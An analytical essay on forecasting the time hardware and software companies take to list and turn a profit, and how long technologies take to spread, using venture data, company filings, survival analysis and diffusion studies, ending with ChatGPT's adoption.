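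Ritter's data show how old technology companies typically were when they listed in each year. Across 3,378 technology listings from 1980 to 2025, the median age was eight years, but it was four in 1999, during the internet boom, and 12 in 2025. A listing is also weaker evidence that a company is profitable than it once was, since 91% of the technology companies that listed in 1980 were profitable, compared with 24% in 2025. The technology group mixes hardware and software, from internet companies to makers of network equipment, so these figures can't isolate any extra time that hardware companies take.

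Uber was a typical age when it listed, as the median that year was 11 years. When SpaceX listed, it was twice as old as the typical technology company that had listed the year before.

Carta's data also suggest that software companies are slower than their reputation. *Startups take forever* (Walker, 2026) reports that the median company that raised a Series D in 2025 was about eight years old and might still be two to five years from an exit. The implied total of 10 to 13 years agrees with Ritter's median. *Venture-Backed Founders Should Expect a Decade-Long Journey* (Walker, 2026) adds that founders spend years even at companies that eventually close. Comparisons that make hardware look many times slower often use a standard of software success that few software companies meet, such as an app worth billions within three years.

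### Companies missing from the data

All these samples consist largely of companies that venture investors chose to fund. Those investors have a reason to avoid slow companies, because a venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years. *Innovating to Net Zero* (Dalla Fontana and Nanda, 2022) explains that start-ups with a physical product often take longer than that, especially if they need to build factories. Early tests also cost more and take longer than they do in software.

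Dalla Fontana and Nanda studied US patents on climate technology from 2000 to 2020 and found investors moving away from slow fields. Among the climate patents of venture-backed companies, the share in science-heavy areas such as energy storage and carbon capture fell from over 70% in 2012 to about 55% in 2020. Hardware, energy, materials and resources together received about 10% of all US venture capital in 2020, down from a high of 40% earlier in the period. The study did not measure how long companies took, so it gives no figure for the delay.

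If investors turn away the ventures that look slowest, the hardware companies in the databases are faster than hardware companies in general, so the measured penalties would be too low for a carbon-capture plant that depends on grants. The bias matters less for a venture-backed robot maker, because investors have already judged that it might succeed within the life of a fund.

Companies also leave the data when they fail, and studies disagree about whether deep-tech companies fail more often. Brigl and colleagues found that deep-tech start-ups were half as likely as regular ones to survive beyond the seed stage. McKinsey found that about 2.5% of each group got from seed to Series D. Dealroom reports that US deep-tech companies reach Series D at twice the rate of regular ones. Different definitions, regions and periods may explain some of the disagreement. Region clearly matters, since HTGF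 found that 10% of European deep-tech companies went from Series A to Series B, compared with 24% in North America. If McKinsey's rate is right, figures for the time to reach Series D cover only about one in 40 seed-stage companies.

### How large the hardware penalty is

The table shows how long deep tech took compared with other tech at each milestone. A figure of 1.25 means that deep tech took 25% longer, and a figure below 1 means that it was faster.

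| Milestone | Deep tech's time as a multiple of other tech's | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each new funding round, seed to Series D | 1.25 to 1.4 | BCG |
| Revenue from $1 million to $5 million | 1.35 | Brigl and colleagues |
| Revenue from $5 million to $10 million | 1.39 | Brigl and colleagues |
| Valuation of $1 billion | 0.7 to 1.1 | McKinsey |
| Exit above $500 million | about 0.9 | Coding VC |
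| First product, first revenue or first profit | not measured | |

The multiples are much larger for SpaceX and Uber. SpaceX took 6 times as long as Uber to reach a first working product, 7 times as long to get a first paying customer and 2.4 times as long to list. The listing multiple does not hold as a general rule, since deep-tech companies in the samples are no older than others when they have a large exit.

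For a hardware company that already has customers, it is reasonable to assume that growth takes about 1.4 times as long as at an ordinary tech company, or 1.5 times to allow for the software companies in the deep-tech samples. If ordinary tech companies took six years to grow from their first million in revenue to some larger figure, the hardware company would need about eight or nine. This range is based mainly on two BCG studies. Both come from the same consultancy, but BCG advises companies and investors to put money into deep tech, so it had little reason to exaggerate the delay.

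The multiples of 6 and 7 are harder to judge, because no large sample covers the years from founding to a first product. They may be about right for a rocket and far too high for a machine made from parts that suppliers already sell. A forecaster who needs to estimate this period should look up how long similar machines took to develop and add that time separately, instead of stretching a software company's schedule by 40%.

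## Building a set of comparable companies and counting the failures

No large sample measures the years from founding to first profit, so a forecaster who needs that figure has to collect the cases. It is best to write down a rule for which companies count before looking up how long any of them took, and to make it specific enough that another person applying it would arrive at the same list. Without a rule, it is easy to remember only the slow hardware companies and the fast software companies.

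A workable rule for this question has four parts:

- The company began business between 1993 and 2013.
- Its shares have traded on a US stock exchange, so it has published audited accounts.
- The clock starts in the year the company began, according to its own filings.
- The clock stops at the first full financial year with a net profit.

US regulators began putting company filings online in the mid-1990s, so companies of this age are easy to check. Even a company founded in 2013 had 12 years to make a profit by the end of 2025. Net profit is a flawed milestone, but every listed company reports it.

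The table lists 14 well-known companies that meet the rule. It leaves out SpaceX and Uber, which also meet it, because they prompted the question and a test should use other cases. Nvidia and Salesforce end their financial years in January, so a profit for the year to January 1999 counts as a 1998 profit.

| Type | Company | Main product | Founded | First full-year net profit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
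| Hardware | Nvidia | Graphics chips | 1993 | 1998 | 5 |
| Hardware | First Solar | Solar panels | 1999 | 2006 | 7 |
| Hardware | Fitbit | Fitness trackers | 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
| Hardware | Tesla | Electric cars | 2003 | 2020 | 17 |
| Hardware | Rivian | Electric trucks | 2009 | None by 2025 | Over 16 |
| Hardware | A123 Systems | Batteries | 2001 | None, bankrupt in 2012 | Never |
| Software and internet | Google | Web search | 1998 | 2001 | 3 |
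| Software and internet | Salesforce | Business software | 1999 | 2003 | 4 |
| Software and internet | Amazon | Online shop | 1994 | 2003 | 9 |
| Software and internet | DoorDash | Food delivery | 2013 | 2024 | 11 |
| Software and internet | Airbnb | Short-term lodging | 2008 | 2022 | 14 |
| Software and internet | Spotify | Music streaming | 2006 | 2024 | 18 |
| Software and internet | Palantir | Data analysis software | 2003 | 2023 | 20 |
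| Software and internet | Webvan | Online groceries | 1996 | None, bankrupt in 2001 | Never |

### Fast hardware companies and slow software companies

Among the companies that have made a profit, the median time to reach one was 7 years for hardware companies and 11 years for software and internet companies. This is the opposite of the usual claim that hardware companies take longer.

Nvidia was the fastest hardware company even though its first chip failed. It stopped selling that chip in early 1996, began shipping a new one in August 1997, and raised its revenue from $29 million in 1997 to $158 million in the year to January 1999. Other firms manufactured the chips, so Nvidia did not have to build a factory first.

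First Solar built factories, but customers wanted more panels than it could make. Its *Form 10-K* for 2007 names production capacity as the main limit on sales over the previous four years, during which annual sales rose from $3 million to $504 million. Most of the panels went to German developers, whose customers received subsidised prices for solar electricity.

Fitbit sold 58,000 trackers in 2009 and 10.9 million in 2014, according to BuzzFeed's *9 things we learned from Fitbit's IPO filing*. Fortune's *Fitbit files for 100 million IPO* (2015) reports that the company lost $52 million in 2013 and made a profit of nearly $132 million in 2014. But Fitbit lost money every year from 2016 to 2019, and Google bought it in 2021.

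The slowest software companies had expenses that the low cost of copying software doesn't reduce. Spotify pays most of its revenue to the owners of the music, so this expense grows with revenue. Palantir paid its employees heavily in shares, which cost it about $1.3 billion in 2020, more than its net loss for the year. Amazon, DoorDash and Webvan move physical goods, so they arguably don't belong in the software group. Without them, the median for the software companies that made a profit rises to 14 years.

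Some of the first profits were small or came from unusual sources. Amazon's *Form 10-K for the fiscal year ended December 31, 2003* (2004) reports a profit of $35 million, after a change in the treatment of currency gains had added $36 million. First Solar's profit of $4.0 million in 2006 was smaller than its currency gain of $5.5 million. Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2020 Update* (2021) reports a profit of $721 million, but according to KTVU's *Tesla posts 1st annual profit but misses analysts' estimates*, Tesla would have lost money without the $1.58 billion it made from selling regulatory credits to other carmakers. All three companies made a much larger profit the following year, so a stricter test would add only one year to each lead time.

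The table's small size is a bigger problem. Ten years after founding, three of the six hardware companies had made a profit (50%), compared with three of the eight software and internet companies (38%). By 15 years, the software share had risen to five of eight (63%), passing the hardware share, which was still three of six. One more or one fewer profitable hardware company would change the hardware share by 17 percentage points. Even if a forecaster had picked the six at random, three out of six would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

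These 14 are also familiar names, not a random sample of the hundreds of companies that meet the rule. They refute the claim that hardware companies always take longer to reach profit, but they don't show which group is typically slower. To find that out, a forecaster would need to list every company that meets the rule and use either the full list or a random sample from it.

### Unfinished cases and failures

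Rivian and A123 have no number of years to enter in the table's last column, so an average of that column leaves them out. Omitting them causes two errors.

Rivian is still in business and may yet make a profit, so its lead time is known only to exceed 16 years. Its net losses from 2021 to 2025 total about $25 billion, based on figures in edgar.tools' *Rivian Automotive, Inc*. But Vimal (2026), in *Rivian narrows losses, targets R2 deliveries in Q2 2026*, reports that in 2025 Rivian's revenue exceeded its direct production costs by $144 million, after a shortfall of $1.2 billion the year before. Statisticians call a case like Rivian's censored. Leaving out censored cases makes lead times look too short, because slow companies are the most likely not to have made a profit yet.

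A123 filed for bankruptcy in October 2012, and the Chinese car-parts maker Wanxiang bought most of its business, so A123 will never make a profit as an independent company. Leaving out failures like this is survivorship bias, and it exaggerates a new company's chance of ever reaching the milestone.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The standard way to include censored cases is a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each age when a company reaches profit, the forecaster works out what fraction of the companies still under observation did not. Multiplying these fractions together gives the share of companies still without a profit at age t:

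S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every such age up to t

Here n is the number of companies observed up to that age that have not yet made a profit, and d is the number of those that first make one at that age.

Take ten invented firms. Five made their first profit at the ages of 6, 9, 12, 15 and 17. The other five have not made one, and are now 7, 10, 10, 13 and 16 years old. The median of the five successes is 12 years. The Kaplan–Meier calculation uses all ten firms:

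| Age | Firms under observation (n) | Firms reaching profit (d) | Calculation | Share still without a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 | 90% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 × 7/8 | 78.75% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.7875 × 4/5 | 63% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 × 2/3 | 42% |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 × 0/1 | 0% |

The number of firms under observation falls from ten to eight between the first two rows because one firm has reached profit and another is only seven years old. The younger firm counts at age six and then drops out because its outcome at age nine is not yet known. The two firms aged ten drop out before the third row, the firm aged 13 before the fourth and the firm aged 16 before the last.

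The median is the first age at which no more than half the firms are still without a profit. Here it is 15, three years later than the median for the successful firms alone. The last row deserves little weight because it depends on only one firm.

The same table can provide a forecast for a company that has already operated for some years. At age ten, 78.75% of the companies had no profit, and by age 15 the share was 42%. A ten-year-old company that is still unprofitable therefore has a 47% chance of reaching profit within five years (1 − 0.42/0.7875).

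The method assumes that firms that drop out have the same prospects as others of their age. This is reasonable for firms that are unfinished only because they started later, but wrong for firms that have closed.

### When some of the firms have closed

Suppose the firm aged seven and one of the firms aged ten have closed for good. Closure is a competing outcome, an event that makes the milestone impossible. The forecaster now has to track the share of firms still open and unprofitable, which falls when a firm reaches profit or closes. Each success adds to a running total of the share that has reached profit.

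| Age | Event | Firms under observation | Share open and unprofitable just before | Added to total | Total that reached profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Profit | 10 | 100% | 100% × 1/10 = 10% | 10% |
| 7 | Closure | 9 | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| 9 | Profit | 8 | 80% | 80% × 1/8 = 10% | 20% |
| 10 | Closure | 7 | 70% | 0 | 20% |
| 12 | Profit | 5 | 60% | 60% × 1/5 = 12% | 32% |
| 15 | Profit | 3 | 48% | 48% × 1/3 = 16% | 48% |
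| 17 | Profit | 1 | 32% | 32% × 1/1 = 32% | 80% |

By age 15, 48% of firms have reached profit, compared with 58% when the calculation treated the closed firms as if they could still succeed. The share passes half only at age 17, again because of a single firm. The same ten firms can therefore give a median of 12, 15 or 17 years, depending on how the forecaster treats those that have not succeeded. If more than half had closed, there would be no median, and the right forecast would be that such a firm will probably never make a profit.

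### Failure rates in the cleantech bust

In *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016) studied clean-energy technology (cleantech) start-ups that raised their first large round of venture capital, the A-round, between 2006 and 2011, and recorded what had happened to each by the end of 2014. Because they chose companies by when they raised money, not by how they ended up, the failures stayed in the sample.

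Venture investors put more than $25 billion into cleantech in those years and lost over half of it. More than 90% of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 failed to return the original investment to their A-round investors. That rate is less extreme than it sounds, because venture investors expect 80% to 90% of early investments to fail. But from 2008 onwards, a smaller share of companies broke even in cleantech than in software or medical technology.

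Looking only at winners would have hidden this, because the ten largest cleantech exits returned 8.6 times the A-round investors' money, compared with 4.2 times for the ten largest in medical technology.

Results differed greatly between types of cleantech company:

| Type of cleantech company | Returned to A-round investors per dollar |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | About $0.17 |
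| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |
| Software and software-based appliances | About $3.50 |
| Financing and building projects with proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other, such as consulting and waste processing | $0.20 |

This is weaker evidence against hardware than it first appears. Gaddy and colleagues argue that most of the companies failed for reasons that had little to do with the wider economy: new science took too long for venture funds, factories cost hundreds of millions of dollars, profit margins were thin, and few large energy companies wanted to buy start-ups. But the finance and consulting companies lost nearly as much without inventing any hardware, so some of the losses must have come from conditions that hurt the whole industry, such as the credit crisis and falling natural gas prices.

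The result also depends on how the study classifies Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion in 2014. Gaddy and colleagues put it with software because software provided much of its value, but its main product was a physical object. The hardware group, second in the table, lost about $500 million and returned five cents on the dollar, which implies an investment of about $525 million. Gaddy and colleagues assume that A-round investors own 12% of a company when it is sold, which would be $384 million of Nest's price. By this rough calculation, moving Nest into the hardware group would raise that group's return from 5 cents to about 75 cents on the dollar.

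About 90% of the venture-backed companies in the data had neither closed nor given investors a way to cash out, so censoring was a serious problem. Gaddy and colleagues left out those that had raised money in the previous three years, because their outcome was still open, and counted the rest as total losses. They defend the three-year limit by noting that 80% of the companies that repaid their investors had never gone longer than that without new funding. But the other 20% had, so the limit would wrongly write off some eventual successes. Leaving out recently funded companies probably also removes some of the most promising ones, and both choices push the loss rate up. Counting every profitable listing as a success lowers the loss rate, because some companies fail after listing. The biofuel company KiOR, for example, listed in 2011 and was bankrupt by 2014.

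The 2006 figures show how much the missing companies could change the loss rate. Of the ten cleantech companies in the study's results for that year, two repaid their A-round investors, so the loss rate was 80%. Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley Cleantech Don't Mix*, which introduces the study, counts 16 companies that raised a first round in 2006. If the other six had no clear outcome yet, the final loss rate could range from 50%, if all six succeeded, to 88%, if all six failed.

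The study counts losses to investors, so a forecaster can't use its figures directly to calculate the years to profit. Tesla raised its A-round in 2004, too early to be included in the study. By the time it listed on the stock market in 2010, the A-round investors' stake was worth about 26 times what they had paid. Tesla was therefore a quick success for its early investors, ten years before its first annual profit.

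### Private companies, founding dates and famous founders

Companies listed on a stock market publish their accounts, but a rule that includes only listed companies creates survivorship bias. A123 and Webvan failed, but only after doing well enough to list. The solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 without ever listing, so the rule excludes it. It also excludes Nest, which Google bought while it was still private.

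The bias has grown as companies have stayed private for longer. Webvan listed in 1999, less than three years after its founding. A similar company founded in 2013 could have failed without publishing any accounts, so recent failures are more likely to be missing than old ones. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing companies when they first raise money, as the cleantech study does. Private companies seldom publish their profits, so the milestone would have to be visible from outside, such as the first delivery to a customer.

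The choice of founding date can change a lead time even more. First Solar gives its founding year as 1999, when it set out to commercialise technology acquired from predecessors. Thompson and Ballen (2017), in *First Solar*, trace the company back to 1984, when the glass entrepreneur Harold McMaster founded Glasstech Solar. It became Solar Cells, Inc. in 1990 and First Solar in 1999, after new investors took control, but it became a corporation only in February 2006. Its first profit, in 2006, came 22, 16, 7 or 0 years after its start, depending on which of these four dates is used. The 1999 date suits a question about how long the new investors waited, and 1984 suits one about how long the whole effort took. A start date of 1984 or 1990 would put First Solar outside the 1993–2013 window and remove one of the fast hardware cases from the table.

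Famous founders distort the record by keeping slow companies alive. Elon Musk supplied $6.5 million of Tesla's $7.5 million A-round. Quartz recounts that Tesla closed another funding round on Christmas Eve 2008, in the last hour before its payroll would have bounced. The US government lent Tesla $465 million in January 2010. Without the 2008 round, Tesla would probably have gone bankrupt at age five, before its stock-market listing, and the table would not include it.

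A very long lead time partly reflects how long investors were willing to cover losses. Few companies could lose money for 17 years as Tesla did, or lose $25 billion in five years as Rivian did. If a robot start-up with ordinary backers develops as slowly as Tesla, it is more likely to close than to make a profit in its seventeenth year.

### Checking someone else's reference class

Two writers could choose different companies from the table, report every date correctly, and reach opposite conclusions. One could compare Tesla, Rivian and A123 with Google, Salesforce and Amazon. None of these hardware companies made a profit before its seventeenth year, and all the software companies did so within nine years. The other could compare Nvidia, First Solar and Fitbit with Airbnb, Spotify and Palantir. These hardware companies all took seven years or less to make a profit, and the software companies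 took at least 14.

Several checks can expose a selection like this:

- Try to rebuild the list from the stated rule. If the rule admits companies that the author left out, look up a few and see whether they change the answer.
- Look for conditions that depend on how things turned out. A class of "successful hardware companies" has no failures by definition, and "listed companies" has too few.
- Count the failed and unfinished cases and find out how the author treated them. If there are none, the median describes only the winners.
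- Check that both groups have the same starting event and milestone.
- Remove the most extreme company, then move the most doubtful one to the other group, as with Nest. A conclusion that depends on one company is weak.
- Shift the range of years. Cleantech companies funded from 2006 to 2011 went through a boom and a financial crisis, and a window that opened two years earlier would have included Tesla.

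A reference class that fails some of these checks may still contain accurate dates. The forecaster can keep those dates, add the missing companies and repeat the calculation.

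## How long technologies take to go from invention to wide use

First Solar made its first annual profit in 2006, seven years after it began business and 52 years after the silicon solar cell was invented. Solar power did not become widespread in Germany, where most of the company's panels went, until 2009. The seven-year figure is useful to someone investing in a solar start-up but is little help in forecasting how much electricity will come from solar panels, because First Solar needed only a small part of the eventual market to make money. An adoption forecast therefore needs a second reference class, made up of technologies instead of companies.

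### Thirteen technologies from laboratory to wide use

The study of 13 energy and consumer technologies by Gross and colleagues is a good starting point because it divides every history at the same event, market introduction, which is the first year in which people could buy the product. For electricity generation, it is the year the first commercial plant supplied the grid, ignoring demonstration plants. The first stage runs from the first laboratory test to market introduction, and the second runs from market introduction to the year when use reaches 20% of its peak. Most of the dates for market introduction and the 20% mark come from one country that adopted the technology early.

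| Technology | Laboratory test | On the market | 20% of peak | Years to market | Years from market to 20% | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (world) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash machine (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| LED light bulb (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | 10 | Over 14 | Over 24 |
| Lithium-ion battery (world) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
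| Video recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb (UK) | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas power (UK) | 1949 | 1975 | 1995 | 26 | 20 | 46 |
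| Solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 46 | 69 |

In the gas row, the second stage includes the 15 years from 1975 to 1990 when European rules restricted gas-fired power stations. The study's medians include those years too. After the restriction ended, this type of plant took only five years to become widespread in Britain.

The median is 18 years for each stage but 32 years for the total, not 36, because a different technology is in the middle each time. Nuclear power is the middle case for the first stage, taking 18 years to reach the market. The compact fluorescent bulb is the middle case for the total, taking five years to reach the market and another 27 to spread. Averages do add up, with 17.2 years for the first stage and 19.3 for the second making 36.5.

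A forecaster whose product is already on sale needs only the second stage, from market introduction to 20% of peak, which varied less than the first. It took between 14 and 21 years for ten of the 13 technologies, counting the LED bulb at its minimum. The time from laboratory to market ranged from 5 to 37 years, so the total for a product still in the laboratory is much harder to predict.

The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years in total, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and other end-use products. Gross and colleagues suggest that electricity generation took longer because power stations last for decades, so utilities replace them slowly, and because engineers need time to develop large units. But most of the gap arose before the technologies were on the market. The first stage took a median of 24 years for electricity generation and 12 for end-use products,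 and the second took 19 and 15.

The same is true of products that created a new market, such as the car, and products that replaced something familiar, such as the LCD television. The market-creating products took a median of 35.5 years in total and the replacements took 27, but from market introduction onwards the medians were 16.5 and 15 years. With only four products in one group and five in the other, these differences are suggestive at best. The cash machine and the video recorder both created new markets, and neither took longer than the typical replacement.

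### Successes and the 20% rule

Gross and colleagues chose successful technologies, so their median applies only to technologies that succeed. It leaves out cases such as the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through low-pressure tubes. Brooks notes that every company formed to commercialise it has closed.

Including only successful technologies also makes recent ones look fast. The study appeared in 2018, so an invention from 1988, such as the LCD television, could qualify only if it spread within 30 years. Gross and colleagues observe that the newer products seem to have spread more quickly, but they want a larger sample before calling it a trend. This selection effect is another reason for caution.

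The LED bulb is an exception to the rule about success. In 2016 it made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes, so it had not become widespread by the study's definition. Gross and colleagues still enter it at 24 years, its age at the time, although it is a censored case. Depending on how long it eventually took, the median for all 13 technologies could be from 32 to 39 years.

The "20% of peak" rule can make a technology look slow to spread if its market kept growing for a long time. Americans owned about 217 million cathode-ray televisions at the peak in the mid-1990s, so the study dates wide use to 1956, when they had 43 million. The country had about 49 million households that year, so most families probably had a set already. The car is a more extreme case, with a highest count of 258 million household vehicles in 2014. The US passed 20% of that in 1954, when it already had about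 one vehicle for every three people. The 69-year figure for cars surprised Gross and colleagues, who attribute it largely to growth in population and incomes over the rest of the century.

For a technology that is still spreading, the rule has the opposite effect and puts the 20% mark too early, because the peak isn't known yet and the study uses the latest count instead. If the true peak turns out to be twice the latest count, the correct date is about three years later for a technology whose number in use was growing by 25% a year when it passed the mark, and 14 years later for one growing by 5% a year.

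A forecaster can avoid both problems by choosing a milestone that does not depend on the peak, such as one machine for every ten households, and finding the year each earlier product reached it. The resulting lead times will differ from those in the table, sometimes by decades.

### The years between first sale and fast growth

Sales seldom take off as soon as a product is available. In *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2014) studied the formative phase, the early period when companies try many small versions of a technology and find out what buyers want. They propose that this phase ends when 2.5% of the potential market has adopted the technology. Manufacturers then typically build larger units to reduce costs, and later produce them in large numbers.

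Bento and Wilson found that the formative phase usually lasts at least a decade, even on optimistic measures. They also cite research on 30 new products in the United States, which averaged about 30 years from invention to commercialisation and another 14 before sales took off. In their later work on 16 energy technologies, the formative phase averaged 22 years, counting from the first two consecutive years of commercial sales or construction. The quickest cases included nuclear power and jet aircraft, which military customers wanted during and after the Second World War almost regardless of price.

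The 22 years seem to conflict with Gross and colleagues' second stage, in which the median technology took 18 years to go from market introduction to 20% of its peak. Different samples explain some of the gap, and different starting points probably explain more. For example, Gross and colleagues start the car's market stage with Ford's Model T in 1908, although American firms had been selling cars since about 1900. A count that starts with the first commercial units would include those earlier years.

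A technology at the end of its formative phase is still far from wide use. On a logistic curve, going from 2.5% to 20% of the ceiling takes another 7.6 years if the growth rate k is 0.3 a year, and about 15 years if k is 0.15. A product that has been on sale for three years and is doubling its tiny sales may be at the start of a fast rise, or it may have most of its formative phase still to come.

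### From the first country to the rest

Two of these figures are worldwide, and the rest describe leading markets. Technologies take longer to reach an average country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and gives an average of 42 years.

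These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri estimate the intensity of use separately, because two countries can adopt a machine in the same decade and end up with very different numbers of those machines. Gross and colleagues' 32 years and Comin and Hobijn's 45 also measure different things, since the 32 years is the time to wide use in a leading country and the 45 is the time to arrival in a typical one.

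Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies reached countries faster than older ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, report that differences in use between countries shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. These findings are better evidence of acceleration than those of Gross and colleagues because they cover many more cases. Some of the apparent acceleration may still be due to selection, since a young technology appears in such records only if it has already spread to many countries. The trend also concerns the gap between leading countries and followers, so it does not show that the leaders now take less time to develop an invention.

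### Whether fast transitions are real exceptions

In *How long will it take?* (2016), the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool challenged the view that changes in energy use always take decades or centuries. His ten fast cases include nuclear power in France, cleaner cooking stoves in China and cars in Brazil that can run on petrol or ethanol.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, reply that these cases look fast mainly because Sovacool measured the time to a 25% market share, while the studies of slow transitions measured the time to 50%. Grubler and colleagues therefore double the times for eight of the cases, which gives 6 to 32 years. The comparable figures for energy transitions in western Europe are 47 to 69 years.

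Doubling is probably too large a correction. Grubler and colleagues say that Sovacool's cases start at a share of at least 1%. On the logistic curve they use, growing from 1% to 25% takes 76% as long as growing from 1% to 50%. The right multiplier for a technology that starts at 1% would then be about 1.3, which gives roughly 4 to 21 years. Doubling is right only for a technology that starts at 10%. Even the doubled times are all shorter than the quickest of the European transitions, so the choice of threshold explains only part of the difference.

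Their other objections are stronger. One is that a technology's share of new sales can be far higher than its share of all units in use. In 2009 about 90% of new cars sold in Brazil could run on either gasoline or ethanol, but a year later such cars were only 40% of those on the road. When the US required catalytic converters, nearly every new car had one within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of all American cars to have one. So correct forecasts of when a technology will reach half of sales and when it will reach half of all machines in use can be many years apart.

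Many of Sovacool's examples also come from countries that adopted a technology after others had spent decades developing it, so the count leaves out the slow early years. Several of the markets are small. A product that succeeds in one place also may not spread elsewhere. Indonesia switched quickly to bottled gas for cooking after the government gave away stoves and subsidised the fuel, but India had no comparable change despite many programmes.

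Larger changes also take longer. Grubler and colleagues compare how long railway changes in the US and the Soviet Union took to go from 10% to 90% of their final level. Replacing steam locomotives took only 12 years in the US and 13 in the Soviet Union, because the new engines ran on existing tracks. Upgrading the tracks took 26 and 27 years. The American rail network took 54 years to build, and the whole transport system took about 80 years in each country.

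Grubler and colleagues accept that one technology can replace another quickly when everything around it stays the same, so they disagree with Sovacool less about single products than the debate suggests. Sovacool's cases are therefore suitable precedents for a product that has been through its early development and fits into existing homes or workplaces, but poor ones for a product still in early development or for a forecast that a whole economy will reorganise around a product.

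### How long software technologies took

To say that hardware is slower, a forecaster needs software figures measured between the same start and end points. The most cited software figures come from a 1985 study by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle, who traced technologies such as Unix, structured programming and cost models. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, reports that these technologies took 11 to 23 years to mature, with a mean of 17. On average, 7.5 of those years passed after the technology was developed but before it was widely available.

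Redwine and Riddle found that a software technology takes 15 to 20 years to mature "to the point that it can be popularized". Their study is often cited as proof that software takes that long to spread, but popularisation was a further phase, with milestones at 40% and 70% of the community. Wide use must therefore have taken longer than 17 years, which brings the software figure closer to the hardware figures.

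The sample also has weaknesses. Locklear (2019) reports in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* that only 6 of the 14 technologies had reached the final phase by 1985, so averaging only the finished cases would understate the time needed. Pfleeger criticises the loose definition of "technology", which covered products, methods and even an Air Force regulation. Most of the technologies were tools or practices for professional programmers, who may have to retrain before they can use them, so they are weak precedents for an app that anyone can open. Redwine and Riddle warned that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

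Brooks's rule that software takes 20 years or more to spread describes one of four time scales. The others are for research, for reshaping the economy, and for publicity, which is much faster. Brooks says that San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, but by early 2026 almost every AI advertisement on them was about agents. Publicity on that scale is not evidence that a technology has entered the deployment stage.

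Unix shows how much the measured adoption time for software depends on the milestone chosen. Work on Unix began in 1969, and Redwine and Riddle date its popularisation to 1982, 13 years later. Brooks follows the same family of software to Microsoft's adoption of Linux in 2012, 43 years after work began.

The nearest hardware equivalent to Brooks's 20 years is Gross and colleagues' second stage, which has a median of 18 years. On these figures hardware is no slower than software, but this doesn't establish that it is faster, because Brooks measures to mass adoption, which is a more demanding milestone than the 20% of the peak used for hardware. The published figures for older technologies do not support a large gap between hardware and software once both are on the market.

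### ChatGPT and the use of AI by businesses

The best evidence for a large gap comes from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

Gross and colleagues count a technology as widely used once it reaches 20% of its peak use. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would meet that threshold if its peak is no higher than 6 billion, roughly the number of people now online. It would then have gone from market introduction to wide use in under four years, compared with eight for the video recorder, the fastest of the 13 technologies at this stage. Brooks's 20 years is clearly too long as a general rule for software.

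The whole path from invention to ChatGPT was much longer than its market stage. Brooks dates the first computational model of a neuron to 1943 and the breakthrough in image recognition with deep neural networks to 2012, with another decade before today's language models. ChatGPT is therefore evidence that the market stage can be very short for a free service that runs on phones and computers people already own, but not that the research stage has become short.

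Weekly use is also an easy threshold to meet, since someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with the program all day. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported just over 50 million subscribers, or about one in 18. In September, 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) put the weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming, at over 35 million, about 3% of the total.

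Businesses have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of US business establishments were using it in the latest results, and another 28.2% expected to within six months. In computing and publishing, the share was above 60%.

The phrase "another 28.2%" is probably a mistake. For December 2025 to May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI and 20% to 23% expected to use it. The second range appears to include firms that already use AI. If the 28.2% does too, businesses expected the total to rise from 25% to about 28%, not to 53%.

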